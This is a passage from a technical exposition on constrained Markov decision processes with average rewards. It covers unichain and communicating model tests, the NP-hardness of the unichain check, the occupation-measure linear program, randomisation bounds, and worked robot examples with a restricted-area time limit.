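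According to Atia and colleagues, Ross (1989), Altman (in the 1999 book) and Feinberg (2009) relaxed this to unichain models. Velasquez looks for a single policy that makes all the states one recurrent class, and places no condition on policies in general. Such a policy exists exactly when the model is communicating, because an agent that gives every action some probability will then keep visiting every state. No such policy exists in model C, or in a simulated world of frozen islands that Atia and colleagues use, because the agent cannot return to where it started.

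| Work | Assumption | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Akshay and colleagues | Ergodic, including aperiodic | None of the three models |
| Ross, Altman, Feinberg | Unichain | A |
| Gattami and colleagues, for average rewards | One state recurrent under every stationary policy | A (and C, if taken literally) |
| Velasquez | Some policy makes all states one recurrent class | A, B |
| Yu, Baek and Lee | Weakly communicating | A, B |
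| Atia and colleagues | None, but the search covers only certain stationary policies | A, B, C |
| Kallenberg | None, but the policy may have to change with time | A, B, C |

### Testing whether a model is communicating

The tests start from the transition graph, which has a point for each state and an arrow from s to s′ if some action in s can lead to s′. A standard algorithm divides the graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. If there is only one component, the model is communicating. Models A and B pass this test. Model C has two components, Open and Restricted.

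A model with several components may still be weakly communicating. To find out, the planner needs to know whether the agent can avoid a given set of states for ever. Feinberg and Yang give a simple elimination procedure:

1. In every state outside the target set, delete each action that could lead into the target set at the next step.
2. Move any state that has no actions left into the target set.
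3. Repeat until the target set stops growing. The agent can avoid the original target from exactly those states that are still outside.

A component is terminal if no arrow leads out of it. The model is weakly communicating if it has just one terminal component and the agent cannot avoid it, whatever the starting state. In model C the only terminal component is Restricted. The procedure deletes "cross" from Open but leaves "stay", so the robot can avoid Restricted for ever and the model is not weakly communicating. With the loading dock added to model B, the terminal component consists of Open and Restricted. The robot at the dock cannot avoid it, so this model is weakly communicating.

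A model that fails this test is multichain and needs no further classification. If a model passes, the planner can discard the states outside the terminal component, because they are transient under every policy and do not affect the number of recurrent classes. The remaining states form a communicating model, which may or may not be unichain.

### Why the unichain test is hard

Checking the unichain condition by going through every deterministic policy is impractical even for a model with 50 states and two actions in each, which has about 10¹⁵ such policies. Kallenberg asked in 2002 whether the condition could be checked in time polynomial in the size of the model. Tsitsiklis showed that it cannot unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

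Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy has more than one recurrent class is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the policy itself, since a simple graph calculation finds its recurrent classes.

To prove this second part, Tsitsiklis translates a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into an MDP. A 3SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies at least one condition in every clause.

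The MDP has two hubs, a and b. For each variable xᵢ it has a state tᵢ (for "true"), a state fᵢ (for "false") and two choice states, sᵢ and s′ᵢ. It also has a state cⱼ for each clause. The agent moves as follows:

- From hub a, chance sends the agent to one of the states sᵢ or cⱼ, all with equal probability.
- From hub b, chance sends it to one of the states s′ᵢ, again with equal probability.
- In sᵢ or s′ᵢ, the agent chooses between tᵢ and fᵢ.
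- In cⱼ, the agent chooses one of the clause's three conditions. It moves to tᵢ if the condition is "xᵢ is true" and to fᵢ if it is "xᵢ is false".
- In tᵢ or fᵢ, the agent chooses between the two hubs.

The agent is at a hub every third step, so every recurrent class contains a hub. For there to be two classes, an agent that starts at a must always return to a, and one that starts at b must always return to b. From either hub, the agent can move at random to a choice state for any variable, so for each variable there must be a separate way back to each hub through tᵢ or fᵢ. Under the policy, each of these two states leads to only one hub, so one must lead to a and the other to b.

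This division assigns a value to each variable: xᵢ is true if tᵢ belongs to a, and false if fᵢ does. The agent can also move by chance from a to any clause state, and from there it must be able to return to a. It can return only if one of the clause's three conditions leads to a state that belongs to a, which means the assignment satisfies the clause. So a policy with two recurrent classes gives a solution to the 3SAT problem, and any solution likewise gives such a policy. A fast test for the unichain condition would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

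The hard part is finding two separate sets of states that the agent can stay in under the same policy. Finding one set that avoids a particular state is easy with the elimination procedure. A planner can therefore test quickly whether every policy makes all the states one recurrent class, by running the procedure once for each state and confirming that the agent cannot avoid that state forever.

### Cases with a fast answer

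NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case, and many practical models are much easier. Feinberg and Yang found a polynomial test that works whenever the model has either a state that is recurrent under every policy or a "stopping" state, where some action keeps the agent in place with certainty. The test has three stages:

1. Look for stopping states. If there are two or more, the model is multichain, because the agent can settle in either.
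2. If there is exactly one, use it as the target of the elimination procedure. The model is unichain if the agent cannot avoid it from anywhere, and multichain otherwise.
3. If there is none, take each state i in turn and find the set of states from which the agent can avoid i. If the set is empty, the model is unichain. If the set is not empty but the agent cannot reach it from i, then i is recurrent under every policy and the model is multichain. If the agent can reach the set from i, nothing follows, and the search goes on to the next state.

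Model B has two stopping states, so it is multichain by the first rule. In model A, only Open is a stopping state. Restricted has one action, which can lead to Open, so the procedure deletes that action and leaves Restricted with none. The robot therefore cannot avoid Open, so the model is unichain.

For N states and M state-action pairs, the running time grows at most in proportion to M · N². With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, the test takes on the order of ten billion elementary steps, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. If the model has no state of either kind, the test is inconclusive. An older method by Kallenberg, which merges states linked by transitions that are possible under every action, resolves only some of these cases.

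The transition graph alone is not enough for this test. Feinberg and Yang give two models with the same graph, each with four states and three actions per state. In the first, each action leads with certainty to a different one of the other three states. An agent can move back and forth between states 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4, so the model is multichain. In the second, each action leads to two of the other three states with probability ½ each. Every recurrent class then has at least three states, so four states cannot contain two such classes, and the model is unichain. A planner therefore has to know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are.

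When every action is deterministic, a model is unichain unless its graph contains two cycles with no state in common, counting an action that stays in place as a cycle. McCuaig showed in 1993 that this can be checked in polynomial time.

### Should a planner assume that the model is unichain?

Most work on average rewards assumes a unichain model, according to Uribe Muriel and colleagues. Atia and colleagues object that this assumption means "severely limiting the applicability" of the methods, because it excludes any model with two places where the agent could settle. They give an example of a three-state unichain model that becomes multichain when one state gains an action that keeps the agent there. By the same reasoning, any robot that can wait in two different places has a multichain model.

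Taking away the option to wait often does not make a model unichain. In Velasquez's example, a robot on a four-by-four grid must spend at least 70% of its time at communication links while recharging and checking a meeting point. The robot can go back and forth between two neighbouring squares, or between two others elsewhere on the grid, so the model is multichain.

Unreliable movement does not necessarily help either. On the ice in Atia and colleagues' island world, a robot that tries to go right or left slips to the square above or below 10% of the time. If it goes right in columns 1 and 3 and left in columns 2 and 4, it never leaves the pair of columns it starts in, however often it slips. The objection is therefore strong for robots that move around a map.

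It is much weaker for systems that keep returning to some state regardless of the policy. Feinberg and Yang point to queues and inventories, where this state is usually an empty or a full buffer. Gattami and colleagues take the example of a single-server queue from Altman's book. At each step the controller sets the probability u that the server finishes with a customer and the probability v that a new one arrives. The queue gets shorter with probability u · (1 − v). If u stays above some positive level and v stays below some level less than one, every policy empties the queue again and again, so the model is unichain.

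But this depends on which probabilities the controller may choose. If it may set both to one, a customer leaves whenever another arrives, so a queue of any length above zero can stay at that length forever. The model is then multichain if the queue has room for two or more customers.

A designer can also build in a state that every policy revisits, for example by resetting the system from time to time. Suppose that at each step in model C there is a 1% chance that someone takes the robot back to Open, in place of its usual move. The model is now unichain. To spend exactly 25% of its time in Restricted, the robot has to cross with probability p, where

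p · 0.99 · ¾ = 0.01 · ¼

so p is about 0.0034. This is the same policy that discounting gave at γ = 0.99. If the resets really happen, the robot keeps to its limit. If they exist only in the model, to make it unichain, the robot crosses once and stays in Restricted for good.

Tsitsiklis makes a more theoretical case for assuming the model is unichain. Without constraints, the natural assumption is that the model is weakly communicating, which is more general than unichain, easy to check, and enough to make the best average reward the same from every starting state. With constraints, a unichain model has an optimal stationary policy whenever the limits can be met, whereas for any model that is not unichain, there are always some costs and limits for which every optimal policy has to change with time. The unichain assumption is therefore necessary for a general guarantee, although a particular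 multichain problem may still have an optimal stationary policy.

Passing the test does not guarantee good behaviour over a realistic length of time. Suppose that in model A each attempt to leave Restricted succeeded with probability one in a million. The model would still be unichain, and crossing with probability one in three million would still give a long-run share of 25%. But each visit would last a million steps on average, so in most runs of 100,000 steps the robot would spend either all its time in Restricted or none.

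A learning agent cannot run the tests at the start because it lacks the knowledge they require. Uribe Muriel and colleagues therefore skip them and provisionally assume that the model is unichain and has a state that is recurrent under every policy. Someone who knows the system may be able to justify this assumption without knowing any exact probabilities, by naming a state that no policy can avoid forever, such as an empty queue or a newly replaced machine.

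## Solving the unichain case with a linear program

If a model is unichain, a planner can find the best policy that meets a set of long-run limits by solving one linear program. The unknowns are x(s, a), the long-run share of time spent in state s taking action a, and the planner then works out the policy from them. Kallenberg reports that Manne and De Ghellinck both published the program for ergodic models without limits in 1960. Denardo extended it to unichain models in 1970, and Derman's book added the limits.

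Searching over the action probabilities directly is harder, because long-run averages are linear in the shares of time but not in these probabilities. In model A, a robot that crosses with probability p earns (1 + 5p) / (1 + 2p) per step. In a larger model, such fractions contain products of probabilities from many states.

### The program line by line

For a model with m limits, the program is:

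maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′
- Σ x(s, a) = 1
- Σ x(s, a) · cₖ(s, a) ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, m
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The objective is the long-run average reward, written as a weighted sum of the shares.

The first condition, flow balance, is that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. Adding up the balance equations for all the states gives the sum of all the shares on both sides, so any one of the equations follows from the others.

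The second condition makes the shares add up to one. Without it, the planner could double every share and the balance would still hold. The third condition has one line for each limit, which for the robot is x(Restricted, leave) ≤ 0.25. The last condition rules out negative shares of time.

The program looks like the one for discounted limits with γ set to one. The term (1 − γ) · β(s′) then vanishes, so the starting distribution no longer appears. The program also needs a separate equation to fix the total, which in the discounted program follows from the balance equations.

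A model with 1,000 states and ten actions in each gives a linear program with 10,000 unknowns and 1,001 equations, plus one inequality for each limit. The planner does not have to list the deterministic policies.

### Reading off the policy

The planner reads off the policy in the same way as for discounted limits. Wherever the total share x(s) is above zero, the policy is

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s)

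To spend 75% of its time in a state and 12.5% of its time taking a particular action there, the agent must choose that action on one sixth of its visits.

In states where x(s) is zero, the planner may again choose any action, but here this freedom depends on the unichain assumption. The agent eventually stops visiting these states, and it ends up in the same recurrent class whatever it does there.

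### Why the planned shares are the ones that occur

The argument has three steps, and only the last one needs the model to be unichain.

First, no policy can do better than the program's optimum, even if it changes with time or depends on the past. In any run, the number of times the agent enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one. After n steps, the two sides of the balance equation differ by at most 1/n in expectation, which goes to zero as n grows. So the long-run shares of every policy satisfy the balance equations, and if the policy also meets the limits, its shares are a feasible solution of the program. If the running averages don't converge, the same is true of every set of shares that they repeatedly approach.

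Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, proved a similar result for the shares counted in a single run. Under any policy, the probability that these shares lie more than a given distance from the set of vectors satisfying the balance equations falls exponentially with the length of the run. An agent that varies its behaviour over time could still beat the best long-run average in a short run, but the chance of beating it by a substantial amount quickly becomes tiny as the run gets longer.

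Second, the shares x(s) satisfy the balance equations of the policy that the planner reads off. By construction x(s) · π(a | s) = x(s, a), so the program's first condition becomes

x(s′) = Σₛ x(s) · Pπ(s′ | s) for every state s′

States with x(s) = 0 add nothing to the right side, whichever action the planner picks for them. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out, if the starting state is drawn according to the shares x(s), the agent's state therefore has the same distribution at every later step.

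Third, these balance equations have only one solution if the policy has a single recurrent class. Suppose there were two different solutions, each adding up to one. Their difference would also satisfy the balance equations, and it would be positive in some states and negative in others. We can treat these values as amounts that move between states according to the transition probabilities. If a positive and a negative amount reached the same state, they would partly cancel and the totals would shrink. But the balance equations keep the difference the same at every step, so nothing can cancel. The positive amounts must therefore stay within one set of states and the negative amounts within another. Each set would contain a recurrent class, so the policy would have at least two.

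In a unichain model, the only solution is the policy's long-run distribution, and the agent settles into it from every starting state. This also holds for randomised policies, which have one recurrent class if every deterministic policy does. In model B, the second step still works but the third can fail, because a policy may have two recurrent classes.

Together, the three steps show that the vectors that satisfy the balance equations, sum to one and have no negative entries are exactly the occupation measures of stationary policies. Yu and colleagues cite Altman's book for this result and note that it turns the constrained problem into a linear program.

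### How closely solutions and policies correspond

In an ergodic model the correspondence is one to one. Kallenberg proves that each stationary policy gives a different solution and that dividing x(s, a) by x(s) recovers the policy exactly. Without limits, the deterministic policies correspond to the corners, or vertices, of the set of solutions. (A vertex is a solution that does not lie between two others.)

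In a unichain model, each solution still corresponds to a policy, but it may correspond to more than one. Suppose the robot in model A had an extra action in the Restricted area, "hurry", which always takes it back to Open. If the robot never crosses from Open, its long-run shares are the same whether its rule for the Restricted area is "leave" or "hurry", because its long-run share of time there is zero. Policies with the same solution can differ only in states with a share of zero.

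Such differences may matter to the designer even though they do not affect the program. A robot that starts in the Restricted area gets out after two steps on average if it uses "leave", but after one step if it uses "hurry". Kallenberg calls the average reward "too little selective" because it does not count what happens in transient states. He also covers a stricter criterion, bias optimality, which Blackwell introduced in 1962. A bias-optimal policy has the highest total reward above the long-run rate among the policies with the best average. A planner who does not want to solve this harder problem can at least choose, in each state with a share of zero, an action that leads quickly and safely to the states the agent is meant to occupy.

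Rounding errors can also make a solver return shares such as 10⁻¹² where the exact answer is zero. Kallenberg proves that in a unichain model the long-run shares change continuously with the policy, so a small enough error in the action probabilities has only a small effect on the shares. How small the error must be depends on the model. In model A, raising the crossing probability by one in a million changes the Restricted share by about one in a million. In the version of model A where each attempt to leave succeeds with probability one in a million, the same error would raise the share from 25% to 57%.

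### Model A in full

The robot's program has three unknowns, which can be written as x(stay), x(cross) and x(leave):

maximise x(stay) + 3 · x(leave), subject to

- Open: x(stay) + x(cross) = x(stay) + ½ · x(leave)
- Restricted: x(leave) = x(cross) + ½ · x(leave)
- Total: x(stay) + x(cross) + x(leave) = 1
- Limit: x(leave) ≤ ¼
- no share below zero

Crossing has no term in the objective because it earns nothing. Both balance equations reduce to x(cross) = ½ · x(leave), since the robot spends two steps in the Restricted area for each crossing. The total then gives x(stay) = 1 − 1.5 · x(leave), and the average reward becomes

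1 − 1.5 · x(leave) + 3 · x(leave) = 1 + 1.5 · x(leave)

Each extra unit of time in the Restricted area earns 3 but displaces 1.5 units of staying in Open, which would have earned 1 each. The net gain is 1.5, so the robot should use its whole allowance:

| Share | Value |
|---|---|
| x(Open, stay) | 5/8 |
| x(Open, cross) | 1/8 |
| x(Restricted, leave) | 1/4 |

The robot spends three quarters of its time in Open and crosses on one eighth of all steps, so whenever it is in Open it crosses with probability (1/8) / (3/4) = 1/6. It earns 5/8 + 3/4 = 11/8, or 1.375 per step, compared with 1.25 for p = 1/10. The crossing probability in the discounted policies for model A also approaches 1/6 as γ tends to one.

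The best policy has to randomise, since the only deterministic policies are "never cross", which earns just 1, and "always cross", which breaks the limit.

The set of possible occupation measures is a line segment between these two policies. "Never cross" is at one end, with shares of 1, 0 and 0 for staying, crossing and leaving. "Always cross" is at the other, with shares of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The limit cuts the segment three eighths of the way along, so the solution is

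⅝ · (1, 0, 0) + ⅜ · (0, ⅓, ⅔) = (⅝, ⅛, ¼)

The weights apply to shares of all steps, and a robot that always crosses is in Open on only a third of its steps. The weight of ⅜ is therefore not the crossing probability, which the planner has to find by dividing by x(s). A robot that crossed with probability ⅜ would spend 43% of its time in the Restricted area.

Kallenberg shows that, for ergodic models without limits, the standard simplex method is a form of policy improvement, which starts with some policy and repeatedly switches to better actions. Each simplex step changes the action in a single state. In model A, a solver that starts at "never cross" can raise the reward by moving towards "always cross". Without a limit it would reach "always cross", but with the 25% limit it has to stop partway, at a randomised policy.

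### What a looser limit is worth

If the limit is b instead of 25%, the same calculation gives the best average reward as a function of b:

v(b) = 1 + 1.5b for b between 0 and 2/3, and v(b) = 2 above that

The crossing probability is b / (2 · (1 − b)) up to b = 2/3, and 1 from then on.

| Limit on Restricted | Share staying in Open | Crossing probability | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
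| 10% | 85% | 1/18 | 1.15 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 1/6 | 1.375 |
| 50% | 25% | 1/2 | 1.75 |
| 66.7% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |

Each extra percentage point of allowance is worth 0.015 per step until the limit reaches two thirds, and nothing after that. The slope of 1.5 is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, which most solvers report with the solution. Kallenberg lists this kind of sensitivity analysis among the advantages of linear programming, since the planner can see how the answer changes when the data change.

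The reward rises in proportion to the limit, but the crossing probability does not. Doubling the limit from 25% to 50% triples the robot's crossing probability. A designer who tuned the crossing probability by hand would have to account for this, whereas the linear program takes the limit directly as an input.

In larger models, the best reward as a function of the limit may have several straight sections, each with a lower slope than the one before. The slope never increases as the limit is loosened, because averaging the solutions for two limits gives a valid solution for the limit halfway between, with a reward halfway between the two rewards. The best reward for the middle limit is therefore at least that high.

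### How much randomisation a policy needs

In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989), Ross proved that an agent in a unichain model with m limits has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most m states, provided the limits can be met. More precisely, the policy's "degree of randomisation" is at most m. The degree counts the extra actions the policy uses, so a state where it randomises between two actions adds one, and a state where it randomises between three adds two. A linear program finds such a policy.

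The reason is that a vertex cannot have more positive unknowns than there are independent equations. If a linear program has an optimal solution, at least one vertex is optimal, so the planner only needs to count how many unknowns can be positive there:

1. Turn each limit into an equation by adding an unknown for the unused part of the allowance. The robot's limit becomes x(leave) + unused = ¼.
2. Let n be the number of states with a positive share. No flow enters the other states, so their balance equations contain only zeros and can be dropped.
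3. Of the n remaining balance equations, one follows from the others. That leaves n − 1, and with the total and the m limits there are at most n + m independent equations.
4. At most n + m unknowns can therefore be positive. Each of the n states needs at least one positive x(s, a), so no more than m are left over for extra actions.

In states with a share of zero, the planner can simply choose one action, so these states add no randomisation.

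In model A, n is 2 and m is 1, so at most three unknowns can be positive. With the limit at 25%, these are x(stay), x(cross) and x(leave), and the policy randomises in one state. If the limit were 80%, the robot would always cross and part of the allowance would be unused. The three positive unknowns would then be x(cross), x(leave) and the unused allowance, so the policy would not randomise.

More generally, each limit the policy does not fully use lowers the bound by one. A rule such as "between 10% and 25% of the time in Restricted" counts as two limits, but a policy cannot be at 10% and 25% at once, so the rule requires at most one extra action. If there are no limits, m is zero, so a deterministic policy is optimal.

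The extra actions may all be in the same state. For example, suppose a machine has one state and three speeds, which earn 1, 2 and 3 per step, and each of the two higher speeds may be used for at most 20% of the steps. The best policy uses the lowest speed for 60% of the steps and each of the others for 20%. It randomises in one state, but its degree is two, one for each limit.

For a model with 1,000 states and two limits, the theorem guarantees an optimal policy that makes a fixed choice in at least 998 states, so people can inspect it almost like a deterministic policy. The simplex method always ends at a vertex, so it produces such a policy. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, may stop between optimal vertices if several are tied, giving a policy that can randomise more than necessary. Many solvers can then move to a vertex in an extra step.

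*Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the bound of m randomisations to models with a countably infinite set of states, under very general conditions. An agent with a single limit can avoid randomisation by switching between actions on a fixed schedule, but its policy is then no longer stationary.

### When no policy meets the limits

The linear program either has an optimal solution or is infeasible. Its objective cannot grow without end, because all the shares lie between zero and one. Without the limits there is always a feasible solution, since every stationary policy provides one. If the program is infeasible, the limits must be the cause.

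Suppose a designer wants the robot in model A to spend at least 70% of its time in the Restricted area. The balance and the total together require

x(stay) + 1.5 · x(leave) = 1

If x(leave) is at least 0.7, the left side is at least 1.05, which is a contradiction. Solvers can often provide a short proof of this kind by giving each condition a weight such that the weighted sum of the conditions cannot hold.

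The simplex method checks for infeasibility in its first phase. It adds unknowns that measure how far each condition is from being met, and minimises their sum. If the minimum is above zero, no point satisfies every condition. If it is zero, the method has found such a point and can begin to maximise the reward.

A designer can learn more by allowing only the limits to fail, while still enforcing the balance and the total. For the 70% requirement, the smallest possible shortfall is 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. The robot achieves it by crossing at every chance, which gives a share of two thirds. The designer therefore has to lower the requirement to two thirds or give the robot a way to stay longer in the Restricted area.

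Limits that are each possible alone can also conflict. The robot could spend at least half its time in the Restricted area, or at least half staying in Open, but not both, because x(leave) = ½ leaves only ¼ for staying. The smallest total shortfall is 1/6, and it falls entirely on the Restricted area, where the robot would spend a third of its time instead of half. This calculation weights both shortfalls equally. If one limit matters more, the designer can give its shortfall a larger weight, which may change the compromise.

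If the linear program for a unichain model is infeasible, no policy can meet the limits, even one that uses the agent's full history. This is because the long-run shares of every policy satisfy the balance equations. The designer then has to relax a limit or change what the agent can do.

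## Communicating models: when no stationary policy is optimal

A planner can solve the same linear program for a communicating model, and its optimum is still an upper bound on what any policy can earn. But the policy read off from the solution may have several recurrent classes and divide its time among states quite differently from the solution. In model B, this policy never moves between the two areas.

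### The program's answer for model B

Model B has four unknowns, since the robot can also remain in the Restricted area:

maximise x(stay) + 3 · x(leave) + 3 · x(remain), subject to

- Balance: x(cross) = ½ · x(leave)
- Total: x(stay) + x(cross) + x(leave) + x(remain) = 1
- Limit: x(leave) + x(remain) ≤ ¼
- no share below zero

Both states give the same balance equation, so one line is enough. Write R for the share of time in Restricted and d for x(cross), the frequency of crossings. Then x(leave) = 2d, x(remain) = R − 2d and x(stay) = 1 − R − d, and the average reward is

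1 + 2R − d

The reward rises with R and falls with d, so the only optimum is R = ¼ and d = 0. The robot spends three quarters of its time staying in Open and one quarter staying in Restricted, and it never crosses or leaves. This plan earns 1.5 per step, compared with 1.375 for the best policy in model A.

The policy derived from these shares is to always stay in the current state, whether Open or Restricted. A robot that starts in Open earns 1 per step and never uses its allowance, while one that starts in Restricted earns 3 per step and stays over the limit forever.

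No other stationary policy attains 1.5 from Open either. To do so, a policy would need a Restricted share of exactly ¼ and a crossing frequency d of zero. If the robot never enters Restricted, its share is 0%. If it enters with positive probability but never leaves, its share is 100%. If it enters and leaves with positive probability, it keeps crossing for ever, so d is above zero.

### Keeping a small flow between the areas

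The planner can repair the policy by fixing the crossing frequency d at a small positive value. The best solution still uses the whole allowance and spends three quarters of the time in Open, so the robot crosses from there with probability d / (3/4) = 4d/3. In Restricted, it chooses "leave" with probability 2d / (1/4) = 8d and otherwise remains.

Open and Restricted now form one recurrent class. The balance equations have a single solution, so the long-run share of time spent in Restricted is exactly 25% from any starting state. The average reward is 1.5 − d.

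| Crossing frequency d | Probability of crossing | Probability of choosing "leave" | Average stay in Open | Average stay in Restricted | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 16.7% | 100% | 6 steps | 2 steps | 1.375 |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 40% | 15 steps | 5 steps | 1.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 8% | 75 steps | 25 steps | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.13% | 0.8% | 750 steps | 250 steps | 1.499 |

In the first row, the robot follows the best policy for model A and tries to leave at every step. Each round trip loses one unit of reward, because crossing earns 0 where staying would have earned 1. A round trip takes 1/d steps on average, so the loss per step is d.

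A stationary policy can therefore meet the limit and come arbitrarily close to 1.5. But no stationary policy is best, because halving d always halves the loss, while setting d to zero gives the policy that never moves. A smaller d also means longer stays, which can be a problem in practice.

A small d also makes the policy more sensitive to errors. If the robot crosses with probability p and chooses "leave" with probability q, the share of time it spends in Restricted is p / (p + q/2), which depends only on the ratio of p to q. At d = 0.01, raising p by one percentage point without changing q increases the share from 25% to about 37%. The same error in model A's best policy increases the share to only 26%.

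Rounding can cause even more harm. If a solver returns 10⁻¹² for x(cross) and zero for x(leave), the robot eventually crosses and never comes back. The planner should check the policy's recurrent classes before using it, and treat tiny shares as zero.

Alternatively, the designer can change the model slightly so that an exact optimum exists, for example by requiring the robot to choose "leave" with a probability of at least 1% whenever it is in Restricted. Every allowed policy then has a single recurrent class. The best one crosses with probability 1/600 and earns 1.49875 per step.

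### A schedule that attains 1.5

A policy that changes with time can attain exactly 1.5 by alternating ever longer stays in Open and Restricted, in the ratio 3 to 1. In round k, the robot spends 3(k + 2) steps in Open and crosses on the last of them. It stays in Restricted for k steps, then tries to leave until it succeeds, which takes another two steps on average. Each round therefore averages k + 2 steps in Restricted, a third of the number in Open.

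Each round has one crossing, and the rounds keep getting longer, so the long-run frequency of crossings is zero. The average reward is roughly 1.467 after 10 rounds (about 300 steps), 1.495 after 100 rounds (about 21,000 steps), and 1.4995 after 1,000 rounds (about two million steps).

The stays must not grow too quickly, because the running average would never settle if each were ten times as long as the last. Here each round is only four steps longer than the one before, so each new round is a smaller fraction of the time already elapsed, and the share of time spent in Restricted settles at 25%.

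The schedule is not necessarily better over a realistic length of time. The stationary policy with d = 0.01 has an expected reward of about 1.49 per step after a few hundred steps, but the schedule takes about 45 rounds, or 4,500 steps, to reach that figure.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a general version for weakly communicating models. The planner chooses any shares that satisfy the balance equations and reads off the stationary policy. Its recurrent classes are the places between which the agent must divide its time. If αᵢ is the planned share of time in class i, the agent then proceeds in rounds:

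1. In round k, follow the policy inside each class i for about 2 · αᵢ · k steps.
2. After each stay, travel to the next class by the policy that gets there fastest on average.
3. Re-enter each class at the state where the previous stay there ended, so that the separate stays join up into one continuous run of the policy.

For the robot, this means spending about 1.5k steps in Open and 0.5k in Restricted during round k. After t steps the agent has completed at most about √t rounds, so total travelling time grows at most in proportion to √t, and the share of the run spent travelling goes to zero. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the shares in almost every run converge to the planned ones. The probability that the shares are more than ε from the planned ones after t steps is at most c₀ · exp(−c₁ · ε² · t), where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants that depend on the model and the planned shares.

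### The geometry of achievable shares

The solutions of the balance equations whose entries are nonnegative and add up to one always form a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape, such as a triangle or a cube, in any number of dimensions. Stationary policies achieve every point of this polytope in a unichain model, but in a communicating model they may not achieve some points on its boundary.

In model B, two numbers, R and d, determine all four shares, so the polytope is a triangle in the plane. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (⅔, ⅓), with R first in each pair. For a robot that starts in Open, the parts of the triangle correspond to these policies:

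| Part of the triangle | Behaviour | Can a stationary policy achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corner (0, 0) | Never cross | Yes |
| Corner (1, 0) | Cross at once, then remain | Yes |
| Corner (⅔, ⅓) | Always cross, always try to leave | Yes |
| Side from (0, 0) to (⅔, ⅓) | Never choose "remain", as in model A | Yes |
| Side from (1, 0) to (⅔, ⅓) | Never choose "stay" | Yes |
| Interior | Use all four actions | Yes |
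| Side from (0, 0) to (1, 0), without its corners | Divide the time between the areas without ever crossing | No |

The achievable set is therefore the triangle without the side from (0, 0) to (1, 0), except that it includes those two corners. It is not convex, because it contains both corners but none of the points on the line segment between them.

The missing side doesn't matter when reward is the only concern, because a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, and a deterministic policy achieves each corner. But a limit can create new corners. The 25% limit cuts the triangle along the line R = ¼, which meets the missing side at the optimum, (¼, 0).

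The rewards, as well as the limit, determine whether the optimum falls on the missing side. If crossing earned 1.5 instead of 0, the average reward would be 1 + 2R + 0.5d, so the robot should cross as often as the limit allows. The optimum would then be at (¼, ⅛), which the best policy for model A achieves exactly. If crossing earned 1, as staying does, every d from 0 to ⅛ would be equally good, and the planner could choose a solution with d above zero.

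Mannor and Tsitsiklis use an even simpler example, with two states and two actions, where each action leads with certainty to one of the states. If the agent starts in the first state, no stationary policy can make it spend half its time staying in each state. They note that a random start can sometimes help. If the agent starts in each state with probability ½ and never moves, its expected share of time in each state is ½, although in any single run it spends all its time in one state.

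They also prove that in a weakly communicating model, for every point of the polytope and every start, some policy achieves that point. They first show, as in the unichain argument, that drawing the start from the planned shares preserves those shares. They then show that the set of achievable shares is the same for every start. If some point were achievable from one start but not from another, a plane would separate it from the second start's achievable set, because that set is itself a polytope. The plane defines a reward function for which the best long-run average would be higher from the first start than from the second. This is impossible because, without limits, the best average reward in a weakly communicating model is the same from every start.

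### When stationary policies come close

In their 2026 paper on weakly communicating models, Yu and colleagues prove that stationary policies achieve every corner of the polytope and every point of its relative interior, meaning the points that do not lie on any side. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had remarked on this earlier without a full proof. Yu and colleagues use this geometry to establish strong duality, which concerns replacing a limit with a penalty.

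Solutions in the interior are achievable because they give a positive share to every action the agent could keep using in the long run. The policy derived from such a solution uses all these actions, so it can get from any state in the communicating part of the model to any other. It therefore has a single recurrent class, and its actual shares match the planned ones.

The same fact gives a general way to repair a solution that lies on a missing part of the boundary. The planner averages that solution with an interior point that also meets the limits, giving the interior point a small weight. The average is also an interior point that meets the limits, and the loss of reward is proportional to the weight.

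In model B, the best policy for model A can serve as the second point even though it is on the boundary. Mixing it with the unattainable optimum, with weights of 8% and 92%, gives the policy with d = 0.01. The loss is 8% of the difference between 1.5 and 1.375, which is 0.01.

With a single limit, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the program's optimum, provided some policy meets the limit. If the limit allows any interior point of the polytope, the weighted average gives such policies. Otherwise, the allowed solutions form a side or a corner of the polytope, so the optimum is reached at one of the polytope's original corners, which a deterministic policy achieves.

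With two limits, this can fail. Suppose the robot in model B must spend at most 25% of its time in Restricted, and its long-run frequency of crossings must be zero. The program still gives 1.5, and the schedule of ever longer stays attains it. But a stationary policy can no longer cross between the areas at a small positive frequency, so from Open the only one that meets both limits never crosses and earns 1. To close this gap, the designer would have to allow a positive long-run frequency of crossings.

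Yu and colleagues have an example close to model B, with one limit. The agent can stay in either of two states or move to the other. It earns 1 for each step on which it stays in the second state, but must spend at least half its steps staying in the first, where it starts. For a small ε, the agent leaves the first state with probability ε and the second with probability ε / (1 − 2ε). It then stays in the first state on exactly half of all steps and earns

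½ − ε / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the reward is about 0.49. No stationary policy attains ½, because the agent has to use some steps to move. Even a policy that can use the whole history cannot earn more than ½, since its long-run shares also lie in the polytope.

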